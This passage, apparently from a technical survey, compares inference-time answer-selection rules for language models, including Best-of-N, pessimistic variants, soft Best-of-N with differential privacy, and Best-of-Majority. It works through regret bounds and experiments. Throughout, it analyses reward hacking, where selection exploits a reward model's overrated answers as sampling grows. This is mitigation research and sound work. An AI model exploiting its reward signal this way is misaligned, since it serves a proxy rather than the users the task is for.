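Huang, Block and colleagues reply that their method still has the advantage, because no choice of N gives Best-of-N the optimal rate, even when C and ε_RM are known. They also argue that β is easier to tune because it is separate from the compute budget. A developer can choose β once and make N as large as the budget allows, whereas with Best-of-N, changing the budget also changes how far the method moves from the base policy. In their experiments, accuracy at a fixed β was nearly monotonic in N, though they usually had to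 tune β to avoid any decline.

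## Is Best-of-N still suboptimal when answers are compared in pairs?

The case against Best-of-N depends on judging a method by its expected true reward and a reward model by its squared error. In a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Sriraman and Block replace both measures with ones based on comparisons between two answers. They prove that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is then optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This result better matches how Best-of-N performs in practice. Beirami and colleagues note that it beats even KL-regularised reinforcement learning on plots of win rate against KL divergence.

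### Why comparisons?

For an open-ended request, such as one for a poem or advice, nobody observes the true reward r*. Developers have only judgements from people or a strong language model about which of two answers is better. They often use these judgements to evaluate finished systems as well as to train reward models. Sriraman and Block question whether a numerical true reward even exists here, beyond a ranking of the answers.

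Even if it does exist, estimating its size takes a great many comparisons. Reward-model training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the difference between their rewards. If g is 10, B wins about one comparison in 22,000, and if g is 12, about one in 163,000. Telling these cases apart takes a huge number of comparisons, but a handful are enough to show that A is better. Sriraman and Block therefore expect a reward model trained on limited data to be much better at ordering answers than at estimating their values.

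Best-of-N also uses only the order, so multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the answer it returns.

### Win-rate regret and pairwise error

For any reward function r, let φ_r(y, y′) be 1 if r(y) is greater than r(y′), ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The win rate of a policy π is

R(π) = E[φ_r*(y, y′)], with y drawn from π and y′ from π_ref,

and the win-rate regret of a selection method is R(π*) − R(π̂). The base policy has a win rate of ½ against itself, so the regret of a single random draw is never more than ½.

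The pairwise error of the reward model is

ε_pw = E[|φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|], with y and y′ both drawn from π_ref.

A pair that the reward model puts in the wrong order counts as 1, and a pair that ties under only one of the two functions counts as ½.

When answers are either right or wrong, the new measures are close to the old ones. Win-rate regret is exactly half of expected-reward regret. If a verifier that outputs only 0 or 1 wrongly approves a small share b of the base policy's answers and makes no other mistakes, then ε_RM² is b and ε_pw is b(1 − b). A pairwise error of 0.0001 is therefore a natural counterpart to the running example's ε_RM of 0.01.

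With other rewards, either error can be small while the other is large. The earlier reward model that scored true rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 has an ε_pw of 0, but its ε_RM is 0.20 if the three rewards are equally common. A construction adapted from Sriraman and Block shows the opposite case. Half of the answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0.200 and 0.205, and the other half between 0.800 and 0.805. The reward model scores each answer 0.01 too high or too low at random. Then ε_RM is only 0.01, but within each half the errors are larger than the differences in reward. The reward model gets a quarter of the pairs within each half wrong, so ε_pw is 0.125.

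### The guarantee for Best-of-N

Theorem 3 of Sriraman and Block bounds the win-rate regret of Best-of-N for any N:

regret ≲ N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

The first term is the loss from picking overrated answers. The second is the loss from not finding good ones. It uses the excess-mass divergence E_M, which is the comparator probability that remains after we cap the comparator's probability ratio to the base policy at M.

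The proof uses a capped comparator, the policy closest to π* among those that give no answer more than M times its base probability. It also uses the win rate under the reward model, which is what the win rate would be if the model's scores decided every comparison. The proof then splits the regret into three parts.

- The comparator's true win rate exceeds the capped comparator's win rate under the reward model by at most E_M + M · ε_pw. Capping costs at most E_M. Replacing the true reward with the scores costs at most M · ε_pw, because they disagree by ε_pw on an average pair from the base policy and the capped comparator makes no answer more than M times as likely.
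- The capped comparator's win rate under the reward model exceeds that of Best-of-N by at most ½ exp(−N/M). A rejection sampler with the same N draws comes this close to the capped comparator, and Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring draw.
- The win rate of Best-of-N under the reward model exceeds its true win rate by at most N · ε_pw, because Best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely.

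Adding these gives

regret ≤ E_M + (M + N) · ε_pw + ½ exp(−N/M).

For the running example, take C = 16 and ε_pw = 0.0001. If we ignore logarithms, the two terms of the theorem are N · ε_pw and E_N, and E_N is at most C/N. They are equal at N = √(C/ε_pw) = 400, where each is 0.04. In general, each is √(C · ε_pw). (Sriraman and Block write this with the chi-squared divergence, which is C − 1.)

The logarithm we ignored is about 9, but the sum from the proof still gives a usable figure. With N = 400, M = 100 and the sharper inequality E_M ≤ C/(4M), the sum is 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.009, or about 0.10.

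Too large an N still lowers the win rate. In the earlier example, one answer in sixteen is good, and one in 10,000 is worthless but has the top score. The pairwise error is about 0.0002, but the win rate of Best-of-N falls from 0.96 with 90 draws to 0.88 with 1,000 and 0.05 with 30,000.

### No method can do much better

Theorem 4 gives a matching lower bound. For any selection method and any ε below ½, there is a problem with a pairwise error of at most ε in which

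regret ≳ the smallest value of M · ε + E_M over all M.

In the construction, the reward model gives every answer the same score. The true reward is 1 on a small set A with base probability ε, and 0 everywhere else. The answers that the method makes more than twice as likely have a total base probability of at most ½, so the adversary can choose A from the others. The method then returns an answer from A with probability at most 2ε.

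With ε = 0.0001, this probability is at most 0.0002. A comparator with C = 16 can make the answers in A about 388 times as likely, so it returns an answer in A with probability 0.039. The win-rate regret is half the difference between these two probabilities, about 0.019. The lowest achievable worst-case regret for these values is therefore between 0.019 and the 0.10 that Best-of-N guarantees. Proposition 1, the lower bound on samples with a perfect reward model, shows that Best-of-N also needs close to the minimum number of samples.

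Theorem 4 assumes that no single answer has positive probability under the base policy. This is a reasonable idealisation for long answers but not for a prompt with one dominant answer.

### Why the two verdicts are compatible

Huang and colleagues proved that no choice of N gives Best-of-N the optimal rate for expected reward. The analyses of expected reward and win rate have about the same error term for failing to find good answers. They differ in the term for overrated answers, which is √(N · ε_RM²) for expected reward and N · ε_pw for win rate. If ε_pw equals ε_RM², the win-rate term is the square of the expected-reward term. With the running example's numbers and N = 137, the terms are 0.117 for expected reward and 0.014 for win rate.

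Under a limit on squared error, an adversary can make mistakes more common by making each one smaller. The overrated set that defeated Best-of-N with 80 draws has a base probability of 0.0375. The reward model ranks its answers first, but they are only 0.05 worse than the rest, so the squared error stays small. The pairwise error is 0.072, because it counts every misordered pair equally, however close the two answers are in quality. A reward model with a pairwise error of 0.0001 can put a set of answers at the wrong end of the ranking only if their total base probability is about 0.00005 or less, and 400 draws include one of these answers at most 2% of the time.

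Win rate is not always a more lenient objective than expected reward. With the common overrated set, Best-of-N has an expected-reward regret of only about 0.05 but a win-rate regret of about 0.48. The favourable theorem doesn't cover this problem because the pairwise error is too large.

Another difference, which Sriraman and Block emphasise, is that a few very valuable answers can change expected reward a lot while barely affecting win rate. Suppose nearly all of the base policy's answers are worth 0.01, and a comparator returns an answer worth 1 in 2% of cases and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The comparator's expected reward is almost three times as high, but its win rate against the base policy is only 0.51. Lower bounds for expected reward can use such answers, but these constructions have little effect on win rate.

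### How demanding is a small pairwise error?

A pairwise error of 0.0001 means the reward model misorders only about one pair in 10,000, even counting pairs of nearly equal answers on which people would disagree. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, Best-of-N declined even though the reward model's rank accuracy was 0.828. If rank accuracy is the share of pairs ordered correctly, ε_pw is about 0.17. N · ε_pw then exceeds ½ at three draws, so the theorem guarantees no improvement over a single random draw.

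The theorem can also be much too pessimistic, because ε_pw is an average over all pairs, whereas Gui and colleagues show that Best-of-N with N draws depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/N of scores. At N = 64, nearly half of the answers it returns come from the top 1%. For example, a reward model that orders the better half of answers perfectly, places them all above the worse half, and orders the worse half at random has a pairwise error of 0.125. With ten draws, Best-of-N still returns the best answer in the batch unless all ten come from the worse half, which happens about one time in a thousand.

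### Returning a random answer from the top

To prevent the decline, Sriraman and Block limit how much the method can multiply any answer's probability. Their target policy maximises

E[r̂(y)] − R_max · E_M(π), with y drawn from π,

where E_M(π) is the excess-mass divergence of π from the base policy. Lemma 1 gives the solution, which is to return a random answer from the base policy's top 1/M by score. The reasoning is short. Raising an answer's ratio above M costs R_max per unit of added probability and gains at most R_max in score, so it is never worthwhile. If no ratio can exceed M, the highest average score comes from giving the full ratio M to the best-scoring answers until the probability runs out, which happens after a share 1/M of them.

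In practice, the method draws N answers and returns one of the top N/M at random, rounding N/M up and breaking ties at random. With M = 100 and 1,000 draws, it returns one of the ten highest-scoring answers. If N is no larger than M, only one answer qualifies, and the method is the same as Best-of-N. Unlike InferenceTimePessimism, it has no threshold to solve for and no rejection step. It uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't affect which answers qualify.

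Theorem 5 gives its guarantee:

regret ≲ E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N.

This bound has the same two main terms as the Best-of-N bound, with M in place of N. The number of draws appears only in the 1/N term, which accounts for the error from estimating the cutoff from a finite batch, so the guarantee improves as N grows. The proof has the same three parts as before. The important change is in the last part, where the reward model's error on the returned answers contributes at most M · ε_pw, since the method makes no answer more than M times as likely, however many it draws.

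Combining the steps in the two proofs bounds the regret by E_M + 2M · ε_pw + 1/N. In the running example, this bound is lowest at M = 141, where it is about 0.057 plus 1/N. In the example with worthless top-scoring answers, the rule with M = 141 returns a worthless answer about 1.4% of the time. As N grows, its win rate settles at about 0.955, while Best-of-N's falls towards zero.

M still needs tuning, and its best value depends on the pairwise error and on coverage. Sriraman and Block expect Best-of-N to remain the dominant method where nobody needs a guarantee that holds for every N.

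### Where chi-squared pessimism does worse

According to Proposition 2, the regret of the chi-squared policy at its best β can be any multiple of the top-quantile rule's regret at its best M. The proof uses three kinds of answer.

| Answers | Base probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.0399 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Worthless | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |

The pairwise error is 0.0002. With M = 25, the top-quantile rule makes both good and worthless answers 25 times as likely, so it returns a worthless one 0.25% of the time. Its regret against a comparator that always returns good answers is about 0.0025. The chi-squared policy multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to how far its score is above λ. At its best β, about 0.0041, this factor is 24 for good answers and 244 for worthless ones. The policy returns a worthless answer 2.4% of the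 time, and its regret is about 0.024, nearly ten times that of the top-quantile rule.

This happens because the chi-squared policy depends on the sizes of the scores, which the pairwise error does not constrain. If the reward model scored the good answers 0.9 instead of 0.1, the order and the pairwise error would stay the same, but the policy's regret would fall to about 0.0027.

The example also falls outside the conditions Huang and colleagues designed the method for. The reward model scores almost every answer at 0 when its true value is 0.5, so ε_RM is about 0.52, which is too large for their theorem to give a useful guarantee.

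When the squared error is small and the objective is expected reward, the chi-squared policy can do better than the top-quantile rule. In the earlier example of overrated answers with base probability 0.01, the chi-squared policy loses 0.010, while the top-quantile rule with M = 100 always returns one of those answers and loses 0.05.

### Other reference answers

So far, each answer has been compared with a random answer from the base policy. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval instead compare a system's answers with those of a fixed strong model, such as GPT-4. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to this case by assuming that the fixed model is at most L times as likely as the base policy to give any particular answer.

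For Best-of-N, Theorem 6 multiplies the overrating term by L. If L is 10 in the running example, the two terms balance at about 126 draws instead of 400, and each is 0.13 instead of 0.04, again without logarithms. For the top-quantile rule, Theorem 7 gives

regret ≲ L · E_M + L · M · ε_pw + √(M/N).

The last term replaces 1/N and shrinks much more slowly. With M = 141, bringing it down to 0.05 takes about 56,000 draws. If the opponent's answers all score close to the cutoff, a small error in estimating the cutoff can turn many wins into losses. Sriraman and Block do not prove that this slower rate is unavoidable.

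The assumption about L is strong, since Sriraman and Block consider a limit of this kind unlikely to hold for the comparator when answers are long. They adopt it here for simplicity and suggest that a limit on the opponent's excess-mass divergence could replace it.

### What each objective leaves out

Win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse an answer is. Suppose every base answer has a reward of 0.50, and a method returns answers with a reward of 0.51 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Its win rate is 0.9, but its expected reward is 0.459, lower than the 0.50 of a random base answer.

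Win rates also differ little among the very best answers, because any answer in the top 1% already beats at least 99% of the base policy's answers. Suppose two sets of answers each have base probability 0.005. Answers in one set are worth 1, those in the other are worth 0.01, and all others are worth 0. The reward model gives both sets the same high score, so no method can distinguish them, yet the model's pairwise error is only 0.000025. A method that always picks from the wrong set has a win rate of 0.9925, compared with 0.9975 for a comparator that picks from the right one, but its expected reward is 0.01 instead of 1. Since a method must behave the same way whichever set is worth 1, its expected-reward regret is at least 0.495 in one of the two cases.

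Proposition 3 of Sriraman and Block shows the same thing with unlimited rewards. For any method, the pairwise error and E_M can both be as close to zero as we like while the expected-reward regret is as large as we like. In their construction, the reward model gives the same top score to a share 1/M of the base policy's answers. The adversary makes a tiny part of this group worthless, choosing the part the method favours most, and then raises the value of the rest until the loss from that part is large.

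Expected reward has the opposite weakness, since it depends on a numerical scale that comparisons may not determine. Suppose one policy always returns answers with reward 0.6, and another returns answers with reward 0.3 or 0.8 with equal probability. The first has the higher expected reward, 0.60 against 0.55. Squaring all the rewards preserves their order but puts the second policy ahead, 0.365 against 0.36.

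Win rate therefore suits tasks such as open-ended chat, where the only evidence is which of two answers people prefer and a slightly worse answer does little harm. Expected reward is better when the reward measures a concrete quantity, such as money lost or the share of tests a program passes, and when a rare terrible answer matters more than many small improvements. On right-or-wrong tasks, methods rank the same under either objective.

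## Which other selection rules have guarantees of this kind?

InferenceTimePessimism and the top-quantile rule both directly limit how much they can raise the probability of any answer. Other rules moderate Best-of-N by choosing at random, adapting to the scores, or ignoring answers that rarely recur. Their theorems rely on quite different assumptions, and some give weaker guarantees than they seem to.

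### Soft Best-of-N

Soft Best-of-N draws N answers and returns answer y_i with probability proportional to exp(r̂(y_i)/τ), where the developer chooses the temperature τ. As τ approaches zero, the method becomes Best-of-N, and at a very high τ it picks one of the N answers at random. As N grows with τ fixed, it approaches the policy that maximises average score minus τ times the KL divergence from the base policy.

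In the earlier example where one answer in 10,000 is worthless but has the top score, soft Best-of-N with τ = 0.05 and many draws returns a good answer 98.3% of the time and a worthless one 1.2% of the time. Its expected true reward is 0.888, compared with 0.891 for Best-of-N at the optimal N and 0.045 for Best-of-N at N = 30,000.

Soft Best-of-N is the better rule when N is well past the point where Best-of-N peaks. At any given N, soft Best-of-N with the best temperature does at least as well as Best-of-N, which is the zero-temperature case. Khalaf and colleagues characterise the best temperature as the one at which score and true reward have zero covariance under the method's own selection probabilities. If the covariance were positive, lowering the temperature would increase the expected true reward.

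Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, prove a regret bound against any comparator. They assume that the reward model's errors on the base policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean zero. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N,

regret ≲ √(C · ε_RM²) + τ · C + ε_RM²/τ,

plus a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√N. This is the InferenceTimePessimism bound with τ in place of β. At τ = ε_RM/√C, it has the same order as the general lower limit for any selection method, √(C · ε_RM²).

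This result assumes normal errors, so it does not contradict the earlier finding that a KL penalty cannot reach this rate. The earlier counterexample relied on rare errors of size 1, which essentially never happen under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01.

Comparing this bound with the general limit is also not like for like, since the limit comes from errors that are not normal. With normal errors and unlimited draws, soft Best-of-N can do much better, as a short calculation that is not in the paper shows. For any policy π, the average overrating of its answers is then at most √(2 · KL(π) · ε_RM²), where KL(π) is its divergence from the base policy. The three-part proof for the chi-squared penalty works again with KL in its place, and the best τ gives

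regret ≤ 2 √(2 · KL(π*) · ε_RM²).

Since KL(π*) is at most log C, the bound is 0.047 in the running example and only 0.086 at C = 10,000, where the general limit is vacuous.

The main obstacle is the number of draws, N. Jain and colleagues' theorem requires N to be of order exp((1 + ε_RM)/τ), up to logarithmic factors, which is about 10^175 at the recommended τ of 0.0025.

Jain and colleagues also state that beyond some N, soft Best-of-N has a higher true reward than Best-of-N. This is false if the normal errors are independent of the true reward. A higher score then always indicates a higher expected true reward, so the true reward of Best-of-N never declines as N grows, and Best-of-N is the better rule. Soft Best-of-N has an advantage only when the highest scores go disproportionately to bad answers, as in the example with worthless answers.

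### What privacy costs

Jain and colleagues studied this algorithm because of a privacy concern. The human judgements used to train a reward model can be sensitive, and someone can try to find out whether a particular judgement was in the training data by sending the service many related prompts and observing the answers.

Differential privacy limits what such an attacker can learn. A method has privacy budget b if changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^b. A smaller budget means stronger privacy. The noise needed depends on the reward model's sensitivity s, the most that one person's data can change any score.

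Their first method, PrivBoN, adds Gumbel noise to each score and returns the answer with the highest noisy score. This is soft Best-of-N with the noise scale as the temperature. Changing one person's data multiplies each weight exp(r̂/τ) by at most e^(s/τ), and the sum of the weights by at most the same factor, so no selection probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2s/τ). Setting τ = 2s/b gives a privacy budget of b.

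Privacy costs nothing in the regret bound if it needs no more noise than the regret-optimal temperature ε_RM/√C already provides. This happens when

b ≥ 2s · √C / ε_RM.

In the running example with s = 0.001, the threshold is a budget of 0.8. A developer with a larger budget should still keep τ at 0.0025, because lowering it to the minimum that privacy requires would let in more overrated answers. With a budget of 0.2, τ has to rise to 0.01, and the three terms of the bound add up to 0.21, compared with 0.12 at the threshold. The number of samples required is still very large.

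A developer also cannot check whether a budget is above the threshold without knowing C. The second method, PrivITP, avoids this problem by separating privacy from regularisation. It follows the steps of InferenceTimePessimism but adds normally distributed noise to the estimated threshold λ and to every score in the second batch. If σ is the sum of the two noise levels (their standard deviations), then for rewards between 0 and 1,

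regret ≲ √(C · ε_RM²) + β · C + (ε_RM² + σ)/β + 1/√N.

This theorem does not assume that the reward model's errors are normal. The required N is of order 1/β up to logarithmic factors, although the last term may require a larger N. The theorem also requires β to be at least twice the noise added to λ.

At the best β, the regret bound is of order √(C · (ε_RM² + σ)), so the noise counts as if it were extra squared error. In the running example, σ = 0.01 raises this expression from 0.04 to 0.40. The bound may overstate the effect of the noise, because independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 adds only 0.000025 to the mean squared error of the scores, and Jain and colleagues do not show that the linear dependence on σ is necessary.

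How much of the privacy budget PrivITP uses depends on how soon it accepts an answer. With s = 0.001 and noise of 0.005 in each place, releasing λ uses about 0.97 (allowing a failure probability of 0.00001), and each answer examined in the second batch uses very roughly another 0.2. These amounts add up over prompts, so a service with a total budget of 10 that uses 1 on an average prompt can answer about ten prompts before it has to stop.

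### Adapting to the top of the score distribution

Soft Best-of-N weights answers exponentially in their scores, while a chi-squared penalty weights them linearly above a threshold. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes choosing between these two weightings for each prompt, depending on how many answers score near the maximum.

They describe the top of the distribution with a tail index κ. With scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, the model is

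P[score ≥ 1 − u] = u^(1/κ).

At κ = 1 the scores are evenly spread. At κ = 10, about 79% of answers score above 0.9, and at κ = 0.1, only one in ten billion does. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that high scores are common. The term more often describes distributions with rare, extreme values.

Best-of-Tails has four steps:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Estimate κ from the K highest scores, as the average of log((1 − r_(K+1))/(1 − r_(i))) for i from 1 to K, where r_(i) is the i-th highest score. This is the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values.
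3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ across prompts.
4. Return one of the N answers at random, with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1) · r̂/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

Suppose the four highest scores are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the fifth is 0.6. Then κ is about 1.39. If κ₀ is also 1.39, α is 1.5, halfway between its extremes of 1 and 2. As α approaches 1, the weights approach exp(r̂/λ), as in soft Best-of-N with temperature λ. At α = 2, the weights are 1 + r̂/λ, which is linear in r̂.

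The argument for this choice starts from a new regret bound. For a rule that aims at policy π and rewards between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ 2 · (sampling error) − gain + √(C − 1) · (ε_RM + ‖r̂‖) + √(C_π · ε_RM²).

The sampling error is the total-variation distance between the rule's output distribution and π. The gain is π's average score minus the base policy's, C_π is π's coverage coefficient, and ‖r̂‖ is the root mean squared score under the base policy. The gain term is new, and it makes the bound depend on how the scores are distributed as well as on C and ε_RM.

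This bound often guarantees nothing. If nearly all answers score about 0.5 and C is 16, the term with ‖r̂‖ is about 1.9 and the gain is at most 0.5, so the bound exceeds the whole range of rewards. It also does not go to zero with a perfect reward model. Hsu and colleagues use it to compare rules, which requires only the terms that depend on π.

Hsu and colleagues expand those terms for very large and very small κ. When many answers score near the top, the penalty for moving away from the base policy matters most, and it is smallest at α = 2. When high scores are rare, the gain matters most, and exponential weights increase it more than linear ones do. The best α therefore rises with κ. They acknowledge that the formula in step 3 is a heuristic, and they do not prove a regret bound for the complete rule with an estimated κ.

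The pessimistic end of the scale also differs from InferenceTimePessimism, although Hsu and colleagues treat them as the same. InferenceTimePessimism gives no probability to answers that score below a threshold, whereas Best-of-Tails only rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, InferenceTimePessimism returned the top answer 75% of the time. The linear weights in Best-of-Tails return it 40% of the time with λ = 0.2, and never more than 45%, however small λ is. The comparison therefore understates how strongly InferenceTimePessimism favours high-scoring answers.

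### Finding the peak

A developer can try to stop increasing N when the true reward peaks, instead of changing how Best-of-N weights answers. Khalaf and colleagues call this point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the true reward is lower even though the average score and the KL divergence keep rising.

To locate it, they replace each score with its percentile u among the base policy's answers. Since Best-of-N multiplies the probability at percentile u by N · u^(N−1), its expected true reward is the integral of r*(u) · N · u^(N−1), where r*(u) is the average true reward at that percentile. Setting its derivative with respect to N to zero gives

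∫ r*(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, with u from 0 to 1.

In the example with worthless top-scoring answers, the solution is N = 88. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically, as well as the corresponding equations for soft Best-of-N and a third method described below. It needs a calibration set of answers whose true rewards are known, perhaps from a stronger but more expensive judge.

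Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem on the "inevitability" of reward hacking. It requires that raising the selection method's parameter shifts probability towards higher scores, so that the ratio of new to old probability rises with the score. The rate at which the logarithm of the probability changes must also rise with the score. Best-of-N meets both conditions. Under them, according to the theorem, the expected value of any bounded true reward either moves in one direction as the parameter increases or has exactly one turning point. Even taken at face value, this allows steady improvement and immediate decline as well as a rise followed by a fall, so hacking is not inevitable in every case.

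The theorem is also too broad as stated. Here is a counterexample, which is not from the paper.

| Score percentile | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 0 |
| 50 to 80 | 1 |
| 80 to 99 | 0.69 |
| 99 to 100 | 0.76 |

The expected true reward of Best-of-N rises to 0.764 at N = 5, falls to 0.706 at N = 22, and then rises towards 0.76. The published proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N. Its conclusion does hold for Best-of-N if the true reward rises with the score up to some percentile and falls after it.

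For hacking, Khalaf and colleagues require the true reward to rise with the score at the very bottom of the range and fall at the very top. If the true reward varies smoothly, the condition at the top guarantees an eventual decline. An initial improvement doesn't follow from the condition at the bottom, because two draws give a higher expected true reward than one exactly when score percentile and true reward are positively correlated over all the base policy's answers.

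The third method that HedgeTune can tune is Best-of-Poisson, which runs Best-of-N with a random number of draws. It makes one guaranteed draw plus a number of extra draws sampled from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, then returns the highest-scoring answer. That answer's percentile is below u with probability u · e^(−μ(1−u)), because the guaranteed draw and all the extra draws must fall below u.

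Best-of-Poisson is meant to imitate the policy with the highest average score for a given KL divergence, because that policy is hard to sample from directly. When scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, Khalaf and colleagues find numerically that Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is never more than 0.007 above that of the optimal policy with the same average score. It takes only μ + 1 draws on average. The exponential number of draws associated with soft Best-of-N isn't needed here, because with evenly spread scores one answer in a hundred is always in the top hundredth of the score range. At τ = 0.01, the optimal policy therefore raises the probability of the best answers by a factor of about 100, rather than e^100.

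This result concerns only the score and the KL divergence, so it offers no protection against overrated answers. In the example with worthless answers, Best-of-Poisson with an average of 30,000 draws returns a worthless answer 95% of the time, just as Best-of-N does.

### Submitting k answers

Some tasks allow several attempts. For example, a programmer can run five candidate programs through a set of tests and keep whichever passes. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting, in which a method draws N answers, submits up to k of them, and is scored only on the best one submitted.

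They assume that there is one best answer, y*, with a true reward of 1, and that the comparator always returns it. Their coverage coefficient has the same formula as C, but with this comparator it reduces to

C = C_∞ = 1/π_ref(y*).

If y* were one exact wording of a long response, C would be extremely large. For maths problems, Di and colleagues therefore group responses with equivalent final answers and treat each group as one answer.

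Best-of-Majority works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and count how often each one appears.
2. Discard every answer that makes up less than a share α of the draws.
3. Submit the k highest-scoring answers that remain, or all of them if there are fewer than k.

The filter in step 2 makes this a pessimistic rule. With α = 3/(4C) and N of at least 16C · log(kC/ε_RM²),

regret ≤ ε_opt + O(√(C · ε_RM²/k)),

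where ε_opt is the reward model's error on y* itself.

The factor of 1/√k arises because the reward model can badly overrate only a limited number of common answers. With enough draws, y* almost certainly passes the filter, and every answer that passes has a base probability of at least 1/(4C). If the method still fails to submit y*, all k submitted answers scored at least as high as y*. Their squared errors, weighted by base probability, add up to at most ε_RM², so the unweighted sum is at most 4C · ε_RM². The smallest of the k errors is then at most √(4C · ε_RM²/k), and the answer with that error is nearly as good as y*.

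In the running example, this part of the bound is 0.08 for one submission and 0.04 for four. The filter keeps answers that make up at least 4.7% of the draws. The theorem requires about 3,070 draws at k = 1 and 3,420 at k = 4, and by 10,000 draws the chance that the filter fails is negligible. As the reward model improves, the required number of draws grows only logarithmically, whereas for InferenceTimePessimism it is proportional to 1/ε_RM. Assuming a single best answer makes this possible, because C_∞ then cannot exceed C.

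ε_opt does not shrink with k. It can be as large as √(C · ε_RM²), or 0.04 here, in which case extra submissions soon stop improving the bound. Setting α also requires knowing roughly how likely the best answer is. If α is too high, the filter removes y*.

Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for every method when C is at least 2k. The second term comes from a case where 2k answers each have base probability 1/C and a score of 1, but only one is worth 1 and the others are worth slightly less. A method that submits k of them misses the best one at least half the time, whichever k it picks. For C = 16 and k = 4, the others can be worth 0.985 without exceeding the permitted error, so the regret is at least 0.0076.

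Majority voting, which submits the k most frequent answers, can fail even with unlimited draws. Suppose the best answer has probability 1/16, four mediocre answers, each worth 0.5, have probability 1/8 each, and a worthless answer has the remaining 7/16. With four submissions and many draws, voting almost always leaves out the best answer, so its regret is about 0.5. Weighting the votes by score does not fix this, because the adversary can compensate by making the mediocre answers more common.

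Best-of-N fails differently, because it may never draw the best answer if N is no larger than C. Di and colleagues show that with a larger N, its regret can be of order √(N · ε_RM²/k), up to the full range of rewards. Their construction uses 2k overrated answers that are just common enough for N draws to include at least k of them, so Best-of-N selects only overrated answers.

They also conjecture that Best-of-N may be unable to achieve the 1/√k rate at any N. A short argument, which is not in their paper, suggests that it can. The squared errors of all N draws add up to N · ε_RM² on average. The k submitted answers are among those draws, so the expected value of the smallest error among them is at most √(N · ε_RM²/k). The regret of Best-of-N is therefore at most

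(1 − 1/C)^N + ε_opt + √(N · ε_RM²/k).

For C = 16 and k = 4, this is about 0.05 plus ε_opt at N = 85. Tuned Best-of-N thus matches the optimal rate up to a factor of the square root of a logarithm, but its guarantee still weakens as N grows.

### The rules compared

The table includes the rules from earlier sections and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Rewards are between 0 and 1. For Best-of-N, the number of draws is also the tuning parameter.

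| Rule | Objective | Tuning parameter | Samples needed | Does the guarantee survive growing N? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Expected reward | N | (C/ε_RM)^(2/3) | No |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Expected reward | β | 1/β, or √C/ε_RM at the best β | Yes |
| Top-quantile rule | Win rate | M | More than M, with an error of 1/N | Yes |
| Soft Best-of-N (PrivBoN) | Expected reward, with normal errors; also privacy | τ | exp(1/τ) | Yes |
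| PrivITP | Expected reward and privacy | β and two noise levels | 1/β, with an error of 1/√N | Yes |
| Best-of-Tails | Expected reward | λ, κ₀ and K | No theorem | No theorem |
| Best-of-Poisson | Average score at a given KL divergence | μ | μ + 1 on average | No guarantee on true reward |
| Best-of-Majority | Best of k submitted answers | α | C | Yes |

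## Do experiments with language models bear out the theory?

Experiments support the theory's predictions about the shape of the reward curves fairly well, but hardly test its predictions about rates. The theory predicts that as N grows, the true reward of Best-of-N can rise and then fall, while that of a pessimistic rule with a fixed parameter should level off. Its predictions about rates include that the worst-case regret of Best-of-N grows like √N, and that it shrinks more slowly than the regret of pessimism as the reward model improves.

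### Best-of-N against pessimism

Huang and colleagues compared Best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism on questions with known answers. They used the GSM8K test set, 512 problems from MATH (a harder maths benchmark), and about 200 multiple-choice questions on college maths and chemistry from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The tables cover four base models: Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters), Phi-3-Small (7 billion), Mistral-7B and Llama-3-3B. They include no MATH results for Llama-3-3B. The experiments paired each base model with four reward models: OASST (1.4 billion parameters), Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ArmoRM (8 billion).

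The researchers generated about 20,000 answers per question once and simulated each run by picking N of them at random, with 50 repeats, because generating thousands of fresh answers for every run would have taken a lot of compute. At the largest N, 8,192, any two repeats share many answers, so 50 repeats give much less information than 50 fresh runs would.

The first experiment varied N on GSM8K, with OASST as the reward model. As N grew, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose above that of the base model and then fell, even though the average score of the returned answers kept rising. With a tuned β, the accuracy of pessimism rose without falling again, and its average score eventually stopped rising. The theory predicts both patterns. However, the accuracy of Best-of-N did not decline with some other pairings of base model and reward model.

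The second experiment fixed N at 8,192 for Best-of-N and used the best β for pessimism. The table shows the results for Phi-3-Mini as relative percentage changes from the base model's accuracy, with standard errors. For example, if the base model got 80% of the questions right, a change of −5.61% would mean an accuracy of about 75.5%.

| Task and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
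| GSM8K, pessimism | +0.87 ± 0.94 | +5.61 ± 0.92 | +12.03 ± 0.90 | +12.44 ± 0.88 |
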